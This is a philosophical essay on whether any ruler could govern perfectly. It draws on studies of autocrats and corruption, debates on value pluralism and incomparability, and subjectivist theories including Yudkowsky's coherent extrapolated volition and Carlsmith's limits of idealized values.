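Limits on a ruler's power may matter more than elections. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a study of 179 countries between 1960 and 2010, which found that the weaker economic performance of autocracies was concentrated in personalist regimes, where one person holds power. Autocracies in which a party, a legislature or the army could constrain the ruler grew at rates statistically indistinguishable from those of democracies.

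This fits Jones and Olken's finding about autocrats without parties, and it supports Madison's view that rulers need someone with the power to resist them. It also suggests that those who resist need not be more virtuous than the ruler, since members of a politburo or junta seldom are. It is weaker evidence about democracy, because statistically indistinguishable results may still differ. Failing institutions may also make it easier for a would-be dictator to take personal control. The researchers allowed for economic downturns before a change of regime, but a decaying civil service might not affect the growth figures until after the change.

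### Does power corrupt?

Many autocrats have been corrupt. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for more than three decades, amassed about $5 billion while his country grew poorer, according to Rizio and Skali. Such cases do not show that power corrupted these rulers, because greedy people may be keener than others to become dictators. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to give power to people who did not seek it.

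In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants the leaders of small groups and let them decide how much real money everyone received. Leaders could choose an option that increased their own payment but reduced the group's total. They did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. In a second experiment, leaders who scored highest on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

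DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, reached a less gloomy conclusion from a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people who did not much care about being moral, but with less among those who saw it as central to who they were. If that is right, power exaggerates differences in character, and Plato was sensible to want his philosophers tested for decades before they ruled. But neither study exposed people to temptations close to those of an absolute ruler.

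Some well-known findings about the psychology of power have not held up. In *Power Posing* (2010), Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that holding expansive postures for a couple of minutes, standing or sitting, raised people's testosterone and made them more willing to gamble. In *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing* (2015), Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, about five times as many. The participants reported feeling more powerful, but their hormones and their gambling did not change. This result casts more doubt on claims about posture than on Bendahan's experiments, where leaders actually controlled other people's money.

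Outside the laboratory, how rulers behave seems to depend on how long they expect to stay in power as well as how much power they have. Rizio and Skali cite research on Russian regional governors, who became more corrupt as the expected end of their time in office approached. The governors had held power all along, so power alone cannot explain the change. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, reports that growth slows as a dictator's remaining time in power gets shorter. If ageing dictators do more damage, growth should recover more after their deaths. Jones and Olken looked for this pattern and found that neither the ruler's age at death nor the length of the reign predicted how growth would change, although 57 deaths may be too few to show an effect.

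There is also some evidence of the partiality that Aristotle warned about. Rizio and Skali cite a study which found that national leaders directed funds to their birth regions at the expense of others.

### What growth leaves out

A ruler can be good for economic growth and bad in most other ways. Easterly and Pennings's list of the best rulers for growth includes Georgios Papadopoulos, who led a military dictatorship in Greece, and Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea, whose soldiers killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980. They acknowledge that their method would underrate someone like Nelson Mandela, who may have changed his country permanently. The method also ranks Dwight Eisenhower among the worst for growth, partly because Europe was growing so fast while he was president.

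The growth figures may also be wrong. Easterly and Pennings cite research that estimated economic activity from the brightness of lights at night and found that autocracies systematically exaggerate their growth. The names on their own list often changed when they used other sources of growth data. Rizio and Skali also looked at public spending on health and education. They found more autocrats who spent unusually little than chance would predict, but not more who spent unusually much. Spending is still only a rough guide to whether people are healthier or better educated.

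All these studies compare human rulers with one another, so they provide limited evidence about whether any human is fit to rule. We could see the same differences between rulers if even the best fell far short of what the task demands, or if many were adequate. The studies support Kant and Madison's distrust of unchecked power much better than they support the claim that no human being is fit to govern. Anyone defending that claim would have to say how good a ruler needs to be, and we can't determine that from growth rates.

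## If values are plural, is there a best way to govern?

Isaiah Berlin thought that even a knowledgeable, impartial and honest ruler would face an obstacle to governing perfectly, because human values conflict. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he calls the notion of a "perfect whole", in which all good things exist together, "conceptually incoherent" as well as unattainable. If wolves have total liberty, the lambs die, so a society that wants its weaker members to live decently has to restrain the strong. Similarly, a judge who gives an offender strict justice can't also show him mercy.

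Berlin was attacking the old and attractive belief that truth, happiness and virtue go together. In *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, a text of his 1958 lecture on liberty, he quotes the Marquis de Condorcet's claim that nature has chained the three together. Many people have also believed that a single form of the good life is right for everybody. Berlin called this a "vast Platonic assumption" and welcomed its decline, according to *The One and the Many*, a critical review of his essays in First Things.

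Not all of Berlin's examples support the claim that a perfect whole is incoherent. Wolves could live alongside lambs if they came to prefer grass, so their conflict depends on what wolves happen to want. Justice and mercy are harder to reconcile. If an offender deserves exactly five years in prison, no sentence can be both what he deserves and less than he deserves. Berlin needs only one such pair of goods, since a whole that leaves out any good is not perfect in his sense.

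But a perfect ruler may not need to create a perfect whole. A perfect soup doesn't contain as much as possible of every ingredient. In Aristotle's terms, Berlin denies that a society could be complete in the sense of lacking nothing good, but it might still be complete in the sense that no other society is better. Berlin expected politics to consist of trade-offs, such as giving up some liberty for more equality. Some trade-offs are better than others, and one might be the best even if a perfect whole is impossible.

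### Conflict, measurement and comparison

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Goods *conflict* if having more of one sometimes means having less of another.
- Goods *lack a common measure* if no scale settles how much of one is worth how much of another.
- Options are *incomparable* if they have no ranking, even as equals, like the tenant's two best flats.

Philosophers have added to the confusion by using "incommensurable" for more than one of these. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that the term covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

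Goods can conflict even when they have a common measure. A doctor with ten doses of a medicine and twenty patients has to turn some of them away, even if only the number of lives saved matters.

Even when goods lack a common measure, it may still be possible to compare every option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of oatmeal, which may clearly be a better breakfast than cereal even though nobody can say how much better. A more extreme possibility is what James Griffin called "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. A ruler who believed that security trumps liberty would rank policies by security and consider liberty only to break ties. This ruler would have no exchange rate between liberty and security but could still rank any two policies that differed in either.

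A pluralist who argues that there is no best way to govern therefore has to show that some options are incomparable, and that these include the best ones available. If only bad policies are incomparable with each other, a good policy can still be the best.

### Three policies

Suppose a ruler has to choose between three policies, and the only relevant values are liberty, equality and security, each scored out of ten.

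| Policy | Liberty | Equality | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A and B both dominate C. A is better than C on liberty and security and no worse on equality, while B is better on all three. The ruler can reject C without deciding how much each value matters.

Choosing between A and B is harder. If liberty counts for 50% of the total, equality for 30% and security for 20%, A scores 6.7 and B scores 5.9. If liberty and equality swap weights, A scores 5.7 and B scores 6.5. The two policies have the same score for security, but A is four points ahead on liberty and B is four points ahead on equality. A is therefore optimal if liberty has the greater weight, B is optimal if equality does, and both are optimal if the two weights are equal.

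If nothing determines how much weight each value should get, policies A and B are both maximal (no other policy is better), but neither is optimal (at least as good as every other policy). A perfect ruler would then have no best policy to find, however much they knew about the effects of each.

Rough limits on the weights can still rule out some policies. A fourth policy, D, might score 1 for liberty, 9 for equality and 5 for security. Neither A nor B dominates D, because D has the highest score for equality. But compared with B, it gives up four points of liberty to gain one point of equality, so D is better than B only if equality matters more than four times as much as liberty. Someone who is sure that neither value matters more than twice as much as the other can reject D, even if they still can't rank A and B.

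Adding weighted scores is also only one way to combine them. If the ruler multiplies the three scores instead, A gets 180 and B gets 200, because multiplication favors balanced scores. So even people who agree that the values matter equally could disagree about which policy is best. They might also dispute the scores, since liberty includes freedom of speech, freedom of movement and much else, and these can conflict too.

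### The small-improvement argument

An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz casts doubt on the idea that A and B are equally good. A person has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a higher salary, would have to be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

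Chang named this the "small-improvement argument". Applied to the policies, with A+ standing for a version of A that scores 6 for security instead of 5, it has four steps:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either, and so they are incomparable.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A would also be better than anything equal to A, just as adding even a coin to one side of balanced scales tips them.

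Critics have mostly questioned whether anyone can justify the first and third steps. People who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher probably still couldn't tell if one were raised by a metre, but the hills' heights are still comparable. On this view, A and B also have a definite ranking, but people are not well placed to see it.

The comparison may instead be vague. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, but for some it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even once we count their hairs. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that Raz's kind of example cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness, because in either case people would hesitate to rank the options both before and after the improvement.

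The philosopher John Broome thinks that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose someone improves A a little at a time until it is clearly better than B. It is hard to believe that A becomes better at an exact point, so there must be borderline cases. If A and B were incomparable at first, then in a borderline case it would be false that B was better, but neither true nor false that the improved A was better. Broome argues that the improved A would then have an advantage that B lacks, and so would be better after all. This inference relies on what he calls the "collapsing principle", which implies that the boundary between incomparable and better can't be vague. Since Broome thinks the boundary must be vague, he concludes that the options were never incomparable and that the whole range of difficult cases is vague.

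Other philosophers have produced many counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and without it his argument fails. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also sets out a formal model in which some comparisons are vague and others are truly incomparable. So vagueness may explain some difficult choices but not all.

Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but she denies that this makes them impossible to compare. She thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls "parity". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with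 this last sculptor. Chang finds it implausible that one small step up the series could make comparison impossible, so she concludes that Mozart can be compared with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough grains does. Chang's conclusion is open to doubt because small steps that each look harmless can add up to a large change.

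Whether a ruler could find a best policy depends on which of these philosophers is right about A and B. Under ignorance, there is a best policy and a wise enough ruler could find it. Under vagueness, A and B have one of the ordinary relations, but it is indeterminate which, so knowing more about the policies would not reveal a winner. Under parity, neither policy is optimal. Derek Parfit, whose view was similar to Chang's, wrote that such imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". On this view, an omniscient ruler would know that neither policy was better.

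### Choosing without a best option

A ruler who faces A and B still has to act. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. If C is the existing policy, it stays in force while the ruler hesitates, and the country ends up with the only one of the three that is clearly a mistake. Choosing either A or B would avoid this.

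As with the two flats, Sen advises taking any maximal option. One ruler could choose A because it protects liberty exceptionally well, and another could give an equally good defence of B. Two faultless rulers could therefore govern the same country quite differently.

If neither policy is better, there is no further reason for the ruler to discover, though some people will feel that a decision affecting millions should not depend on a ruler's whim. The ruler still has to decide how to choose, and might follow precedent, toss a coin or ask the public. Sen also observes that people may care about how a choice is made and who makes it. Citizens might value B more if they had voted for it than if a ruler had picked it for them, and then the method of choosing would change how good the policy was.

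When a ruler makes a series of decisions, it isn't enough to check that each new policy is no worse than the last. Suppose a ruler replaces A+ with B, which is no worse, and later replaces B with A, which is no worse than B. Each change looks permissible on its own, but together they replace A+ with A, a policy that A+ dominates. A ruler can avoid this by keeping track of earlier options and treating the decisions as parts of one plan.

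### When every option has a better one

There may also be no best option because for every option there is a better one. Philosophers of religion have studied this problem most closely, because many have believed that a perfectly good God would create the best possible world. Kraay's *Creation, Actualization, and God's Choice Among Possible Worlds* (2008) distinguishes three cases: exactly one best world, an infinite series of better and better worlds, or infinitely many worlds that no other world surpasses.

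Adams (1972), in *Must God Create the Best?*, saw no good reason to think that a best possible world exists. Perhaps for every world there is a better one. If so, he argued, it would be unreasonable to blame God for creating a world that God could have improved on, since that would be true of any world. Leibniz had claimed that without a best world God would have created nothing. Adams replied that creating nothing would be worse than creating some of the available worlds.

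A ruler cannot follow Sen's advice here because none of the options is maximal. One proposal is to set a minimum standard and choose at random from the options that meet it. The philosophers Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder defended a creator who chose a world this way. They were answering William Rowe, who argued that a creator who could have made a better world could itself have been better. *God and Possible Worlds*, a bibliography of the debate by Kraay, Chantler and Lougheed, covers the exchange. Rowe's objection is hard to answer because the creator could always have set a higher minimum. But if the objection applies to every possible creator, it can't be a reason to prefer one creator to another.

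Human governments rarely face this problem in full. Their money, land and time are limited, and a consistent ranking of a finite number of options always has at least one that no other option beats. The problem could arise for a ruler who planned for an endless future. Such a ruler might have a public fund of £100 million that grows by 5% a year after inflation and can be spent only once. It would be worth about £1.15 billion after 50 years and £13 billion after 100. If a larger fund always did more good, waiting another year would always be better, but a ruler who waited for ever would help nobody. There would be no best year to spend the money unless there were a known end date.

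The lack of a best option can also be harmless. If each improvement is half the size of the last, the total gain approaches a limit, and a ruler can get so close to it that the remaining difference hardly matters. The problem is serious only if the ruler would give up a large gain by stopping at any point.

Adams also claims that a perfectly good God need not create the best world, even if there is one. The inhabitants of a better world that God never created do not exist, so God has not wronged them. The people in the actual world might owe their existence to God's choice and have no complaint if their lives are worth living. Adams adds that God may show grace by loving creatures without first checking whether better ones were available. By contrast, Langtry argues in *God and the Best* that if God can bring about worlds that God cannot improve on, God must bring about one of them.

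Adams's defence does not transfer easily from a creator to a ruler. Most of the people a ruler governs already exist, and they can complain that another policy would have treated them better. Adams's argument fits only decisions that affect who is born, such as very long-term ones.

### Can anything rank A and B?

Utilitarians answer pluralism by saying that only well-being matters in itself. In their view, liberty, equality and security are valuable because they make people's lives go better, so the ruler should work out which of A and B produces more total well-being. Adams notes that Leibniz, who thought God must create the best world, was basically a utilitarian. Leibniz held that human beings should follow general rules because they do not know all the consequences of their actions. A utilitarian's perfect ruler would be much like his God, who is omniscient and must judge each act by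 its results.

This view gives A and B a definite ranking if well-being is a single quantity. But well-being may itself include pleasure, achievement and friendship, which are no easier to weigh against each other than liberty and equality. Utilitarians can avoid this problem by reducing well-being to pleasure, but then they must accept some unattractive policies, such as keeping people content with a drug while taking away their freedom. They reply that no real ruler could be trusted with such a drug. That is true, but anyone who argues for a perfect ruler is assuming a ruler who could be trusted with it.

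Pluralists also point to regret. Berlin wrote that every choice between great goods may involve an irreparable loss. Someone who exchanges £10 for £20 has nothing to regret, but a judge who chooses mercy may rightly regret the justice that the victim did not get. Utilitarians can explain some of this, because the victim's loss remains even if somebody else gains more. They have more trouble explaining regret when someone gives up one kind of life for another, as Raz's lawyer does.

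Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, rejected Berlin's view without reducing every value to one. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he argued that values support one another when people understand them correctly. He defined liberty as the freedom to do as one likes with what is rightfully one's own, while respecting other people's rights. On this account, a law against murder takes away no liberty worth having, and Berlin's wolves lose nothing valuable when somebody stops them from eating the lambs.

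Dworkin is right that whether two values conflict depends partly on what they are. Few defenders of liberty ever wanted the strong to be completely free to prey on the weak. But he cannot remove every conflict by redefining the values. If a government takes land from a farmer to build a hospital, it may violate none of her rights and still deprive her of something that matters to her. Her loss is just as great if we don't call it a loss of liberty. Dworkin would need to show, for one political dispute after another, that the best understanding of each value leaves nothing important to regret.

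His second argument, which is harder to answer, is that being unsure which policy is better is different from knowing that neither is. Someone who has found no convincing argument can reasonably say "I don't know", but "neither is better" is a claim about the policies and needs its own argument. Pluralists sometimes infer incomparability simply from their failure to find a ranking. The small-improvement argument is supposed to provide more support, but its premises rely on the same sort of judgement. People who believe there is a best policy have a similar burden, since they can't assume that every question has an answer just because nobody has shown that it lacks one.

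A third reply accepts that values are plural and appeals to practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular cases. Teachers who mark essays for both originality and accuracy can often agree, without a formula, that one essay is better than another. A ruler may similarly see that security should come first during an invasion and liberty afterwards. On this view, the lack of general weights is no reason to think that A and B are incomparable in actual circumstances.

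Chang's work supports part of this reply. She argues that comparisons only make sense with respect to something, such as creativity in the case of the artists. For rulers, that is usually good government. Since people disagree about what governments are for, the question of whether A or B is better may seem to have no answer until circumstances make the purpose clearer, as an invasion often does.

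Practical wisdom can probably rank many more options than any formula could, but it is less likely to rank them all. If two equally wise and well-informed judges still disagree about A and B after considering everything, one of them may have made a mistake, or the case may permit both answers. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity in the second way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his account, one option is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two options are on a par if reason permits people to prefer either. A perfect ruler needs wisdom to require a single best answer, and examples in which wisdom rules out bad answers do not show that it does.

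### A utility function for human values

Recent work on artificial intelligence has turned the dispute about pluralism into a mathematical question. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, so it ranks any two outcomes as better, worse or equal. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Spizzirri takes value pluralism to deny that every pair of outcomes can be ranked this way.

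If some outcomes really are incomparable, the conclusion follows. In the small-improvement argument, neither A nor B is better than the other, and A+, a slightly improved A, is still not better than B. Any function that gives A and B different numbers wrongly ranks one above the other, and any function that gives them the same number wrongly ranks A+ above B.

But Berlin's pluralism does not by itself make any outcomes incomparable. A utility function can represent conflicting goods perfectly well, as when a tenant trades rent against time at £10 a minute. Even goods that lack a common measure may have a complete ranking. Spizzirri moves from the absence of a common measure to the absence of any ranking, and Griffin's example of trumping shows that this step needs a further argument. (Trumping causes a different problem for utility functions. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that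 if one value always takes priority over another and both vary continuously, no utility function can represent the ranking, even though it is complete.)

A utility function may still be useful even if outcomes are incomparable. Adding up the scores gives 18 for A, 18 for B, 12 for C and 19 for A+. Every dominated policy has a lower total than the policies that dominate it, so a ruler who maximised the total would never choose a dominated policy. The totals' only fault is that they also rank incomparable policies, such as A+ and B.

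A ruler can also represent the gaps. Rabinowicz notes that a list of numbers might describe how two items compare when a single number could not. Alternatively, a ruler could use a different utility function for each acceptable set of weights and call one policy better only if it scores lower on none of the functions and higher on at least one. This method would rank A above C and leave A and B unranked against each other.

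Spizzirri objects that methods of this kind only postpone the problem. An AI system that has narrowed its options to A and B must still act. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time. Spizzirri thinks choosing arbitrarily means giving up the claim to follow human values. This seems too strong. If there is no correct weighting, as Spizzirri maintains, then human values do not favour B over A, and a system that picks A does not go against them. Human governments must make the same kind of choice.

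Spizzirri's criticism of "assistance games" is more convincing. In these models, an AI system tries to learn a person's utility function from what the person does. He points out that the system can be uncertain about which utility function the person has, but not about whether the person has one. If someone chooses A on Monday and B on Tuesday because neither is better, the system will treat this as error or missing information and may eventually settle on a precise exchange rate between liberty and equality that the person never had.

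Designers might try to prevent this by also teaching the system how people want to resolve conflicts between their values. Spizzirri replies that those wishes are values too and can also conflict. For example, some people want a court to settle clashes between liberty and equality, while others want a vote. Adding these wishes therefore doesn't guarantee a ranking, but it could still produce one, since people sometimes agree on how to decide a question while disagreeing about the answer.

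## If values are subjective, can any ruler be perfect?

The ruler choosing between policies A and B had no optimal policy because nothing determined how much liberty, equality and security should count. If values are subjective, people's attitudes may determine this. A would then be better than B, at least for a citizen who cares more about liberty than equality. If hers are the attitudes that matter, A is optimal, and a ruler who carries it out has made the best possible choice. So subjectivism can restore a best way to govern where pluralism seemed to have removed it. People who say that there can't be a perfect ruler because values are subjective usually expect subjectivism to rule out a best way to govern.

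Their mistake is easy to make because "subjective" is a loose label for several theories, which have different consequences for a ruler.

### Six theories and a ban on gambling

Suppose a ruler has to decide whether to ban gambling. If moral realism is true, there may be a right answer whatever the ruler, the gamblers and their families think. A ruler who always found such answers and acted on them would be perfect without qualification. Realism doesn't guarantee a best policy, though, since it may be a fact that neither policy is better. A ruler who was perfect in this sense might also look terrible to nearly everybody. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests that if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird.

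Constructivists think moral truths are whatever the right procedure of reasoning would produce. In John Rawls's version, people choose principles of justice without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or untalented, devout or not. A perfect ruler would be one who always applied those principles correctly. But principles this general may not settle the question of gambling, and constructivists disagree about which procedure is the right one.

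According to expressivists such as Simon Blackburn, someone who calls gambling wrong is expressing disapproval of it, not describing a fact. Calling a ruler perfect would then express something like complete approval of how that ruler governs. Expressivism is a theory about what people are doing when they make moral claims. It leaves open which claims to make, so it doesn't rule out that some ruler deserves such approval. An expressivist can even hold that gambling would still be wrong if everyone approved of it, because saying so expresses the speaker's own disapproval of gambling in such a society.

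If relativism is true, a ruler could be perfect by the moral code of strict Methodists and badly flawed by the moral code of Las Vegas. Subjectivists refer to people's attitudes instead of moral codes, so a gambling ban might be good relative to what a gambler's wife wants and bad relative to what a bookmaker wants. On both views, "perfect ruler" makes sense only if someone specifies whose standards apply.

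Only error theory directly rules out a perfect ruler. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral claims presuppose objective values, that there are no such values, and that the claims are therefore false. If he is right, no ruler is morally perfect, but no ruler is unjust either, so the moral case against tyrants also fails. Mackie thought people still had good reasons to invent rules for living together. A ruler could be perfect at a task people had agreed on, such as preventing violence.

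David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers found that about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question, about 21% favoured constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. A poll can't settle whether values are subjective, but this one shows that experts have not established that they are.

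Studies of ordinary people give a more mixed picture. In 2008 the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told participants that somebody disagreed with them, and asked whether one of the two must be mistaken. Participants treated ethical claims as much more objective than matters of taste, though they treated claims about abortion as far less objective than claims about robbery. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that answers depended on who was disagreeing. Participants were fairly ready to say that someone must be wrong when both parties came from their own culture, less ready when one belonged to a remote tribe, and least ready when one was an alien whose main goal was to increase the number of pentagons in the universe. Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright argued in 2020 that earlier questionnaires had been confusing, and with new ones they found that most answers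 were anti-realist.

These findings make it harder for a ruler to follow people's attitudes. Someone may believe that gambling is wrong no matter how anyone feels about it. A ruler who weighs her distaste against the gamblers' pleasure is treating that belief as a preference, which she would say is a mistake.

### Whose attitudes count?

If the ruler's own attitudes set the standard, any ruler who knows what he wants and always gets it is perfect, however cruel his wishes are. People who hope for a perfect ruler do not have this kind of ruler in mind.

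If the citizens' attitudes set the standard, different citizens' attitudes will usually make different policies best. A citizen who cares more about liberty than equality might rank policy A above policy B, while one who cares more about equality ranks B above A. The ruler can adopt only one policy, and combining the citizens' rankings is a separate and difficult problem. The ruler also has to decide whether children, foreigners, people not yet born, and perhaps chimpanzees count as citizens for this purpose.

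The attitudes also have to stay fixed. A ruler who wants to maximise approval of the government can improve the hospitals or the propaganda, and the propaganda may be cheaper. If it works, people come to love what they once hated. He has then governed badly by their earlier attitudes but well by their later ones, and they may even thank him for changing their minds. Subjectivists need a reason to count one set of attitudes rather than the other, and the claim that values depend on attitudes does not provide one.

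### "So nobody may impose values"

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people contradict themselves when they deny that anything is right for everybody and then conclude that toleration is right for everybody. He called this reasoning vulgar relativism. Many people make a similar argument when they say that if values are subjective, nobody may impose values on anyone else.

For a subjectivist, the truth of "nobody may impose values" depends on attitudes, as it does for any other value claim. The claim is true relative to a liberal's attitudes but false relative to those of a missionary who thinks saving souls matters more than freedom. A moral realist can consistently believe that everyone has an objective duty to tolerate other people's ways of life. A person's view on whether values are subjective therefore doesn't determine their view on toleration.

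If values are subjective, a ruler can't justify imposing values by arguing that they are true whatever his subjects think. This matters because rulers have used that argument to justify a great deal of persecution. But a tyrant who imposes values simply because he wants to isn't mistaken about the nature of value.

It is also hard to say what imposing nothing would involve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes what a very powerful AI should do. One reader feared that the proposal would let a majority coerce a minority, and said that libertarians don't impose their will on others. Yudkowsky told the reader to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

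This reply is a little quick, because a libertarian can say that stopping people from coercing one another is different from coercing them. But he then has to argue that the difference matters, and subjectivism doesn't give him that argument. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that gave every individual exactly what that individual wanted might take a six-month-old's wishes at face value and never bring the child up to be an adult. Parents impose a human upbringing on babies who never asked for it, and most people think they are right to do so. Yudkowsky says that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision," and a ruler who left everything to individual choice would likewise have taken a side on such questions.

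### The ideal observer

People's actual attitudes are often ignorant, fickle or selfish, so philosophers have tried to base a standard on better ones. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly at once. It has no special interest in any person or group, feels no passion towards them, and judges consistently. It is otherwise a normal human being.

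A claim about what this observer would approve of can be true even if no such observer exists, just as it can be true that a glass would break if someone dropped it. The observer resembles Rousseau's lawgiver, who understood every human passion without feeling any, but the observer only reacts. A ruler who could predict its reactions and had the power and will to act on them would be perfect by Firth's standard.

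This only works if every ideal observer would react in the same way, which Firth's critic Richard Brandt doubted. An observer could know that a gambling ban would save 10,000 families from debt and spoil the weekends of a million people, and still not know how to weigh these effects. The observer would have to rely on their remaining human psychology, and two psychologically normal people can weigh the effects differently. Requiring impartiality isn't neutral, because a nationalist who thinks rulers should put their own people first will see no reason to defer to an observer designed to have no such loyalty.

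Full information looks more neutral, since hardly anyone wants to be ignorant. On one theory, what is good for you is what you would want if you knew everything about the lives open to you. In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that even for a single person, full information may not yield one answer.

Sobel considered what it is like to grow up Amish and know of no other way to live. Somebody who has lived in New York can't find this out by moving to an Amish farm, because she already knows another way to live. One could imagine giving her each life in turn, wiping her memory in between and then restoring all the memories together. But nobody knows whether a mind in that state would make good judgements, or whether those judgements would depend on which life came last.

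Rosati emphasised that people appreciate a life through their own personality. A solitary person and a gregarious one would notice and care about different features of the same monastery. To know both lives from the inside, you would have to take on both temperaments. You would then seem to need some temperament to compare them, and your verdict may depend on which one you have.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

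Yudkowsky wanted to base the standard on humanity as it is, not on an imaginary observer. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Most political questions would require imagining a Fred who differs much more from his present self. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. Who people wish they were matters because they have desires they would rather not have. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified later, Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

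The AI would have to keep track of three ways in which the extrapolation can go wrong:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred might end up wanting either of two things.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

It would then look for wishes on which people's volitions agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also thought that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that could justify stopping anyone from destroying it, but not filling people's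 lives with it now. Later in the essay he had doubts about building in such rules, because if every change requires a compromise, people will have to compromise even on getting rid of the compromises.

Yudkowsky intended such an AI, which would have the power to remake the world, as a starting point rather than a perfect ruler. Its first job would be to find out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a constitution, a legislature or nothing at all. If humanity chose to keep it, he hoped it would set a few background rules and leave the details of people's lives alone until they were wise enough to vote directly. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off. He said he might abandon the idea within a year.

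Yudkowsky admits that the proposal could go wrong if, say, 80% of people turned out on reflection to be selfish and voted to strip the other 20% of any say. One reader wanted certain rights to be protected from such a vote. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, and that if he wrote down ten such rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He expected humanity's considered wishes to include a bill of rights, but would not guarantee it. This won't satisfy people who think that rights hold regardless of what anyone wants. Yudkowsky's answer is that somebody has to decide what the rights are, and he doesn't trust the programmers to do it.

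### Which idealisation?

A ruler who claims to be doing only what you would want on reflection has to specify what kind of reflection. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains why this is so difficult. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had himself been inclined to think that people should value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value.

He imagines a robot with the goal of making paperclips written into its code. Its programmers could make it cleverer and then check the code to see that the goal was still there. People have no written goal to check. They have a mix of desires, principles and habits, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a definite set of values. On this theory, a person's true values are whatever idealisation produces, so nobody can check whether it preserved them.

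Suppose an idealised Carlsmith, with a brain the size of a galaxy, wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that reflect intricate patterns of light, which he compares to happiness and abstract jazz. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. If there are no values apart from idealised attitudes, it is unclear what could determine whether the idealised Carlsmith has discovered something wonderful or lost his way. A more familiar case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists, which some people would call education and others brainwashing.

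Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure. One is to choose one that suits everybody, whatever their attitudes, and full information is again the obvious candidate. Information corrects mistakes about means, such as drinking petrol because you think it is gin, but it does much less to settle a conflict between ends. Someone torn between loyalty to her family and concern for strangers may remain torn when she knows everything. Her values may also depend on the order in which she learns things, such as whether she reads the Stoics before or after falling in love.

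Alternatively, people could reflect in whatever way they now prefer. But they may have no settled preference, or a bad one. Some would choose to fix their beliefs early and never hear a contrary argument. A third option is to use the procedure they would choose after idealisation, since they might choose differently if they were better informed. But this is circular, like asking a divided committee to select the best voting system by using the best voting system. Nor is it enough to require that people who have gone through a procedure approve of it, because successful brainwashing would pass that test.

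There is also no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for a million and might catch the first ten's mistakes. A ruler whose every option has a better one faces the same problem, but here it affects the standard for judging options as well as the options themselves.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. It can help someone get what he already wants, as when Fred is told where the diamond is, or it can determine what he wants, as when Carlsmith is turned into a being who loves mirrors. Carlsmith's objections are much more damaging to the second use.

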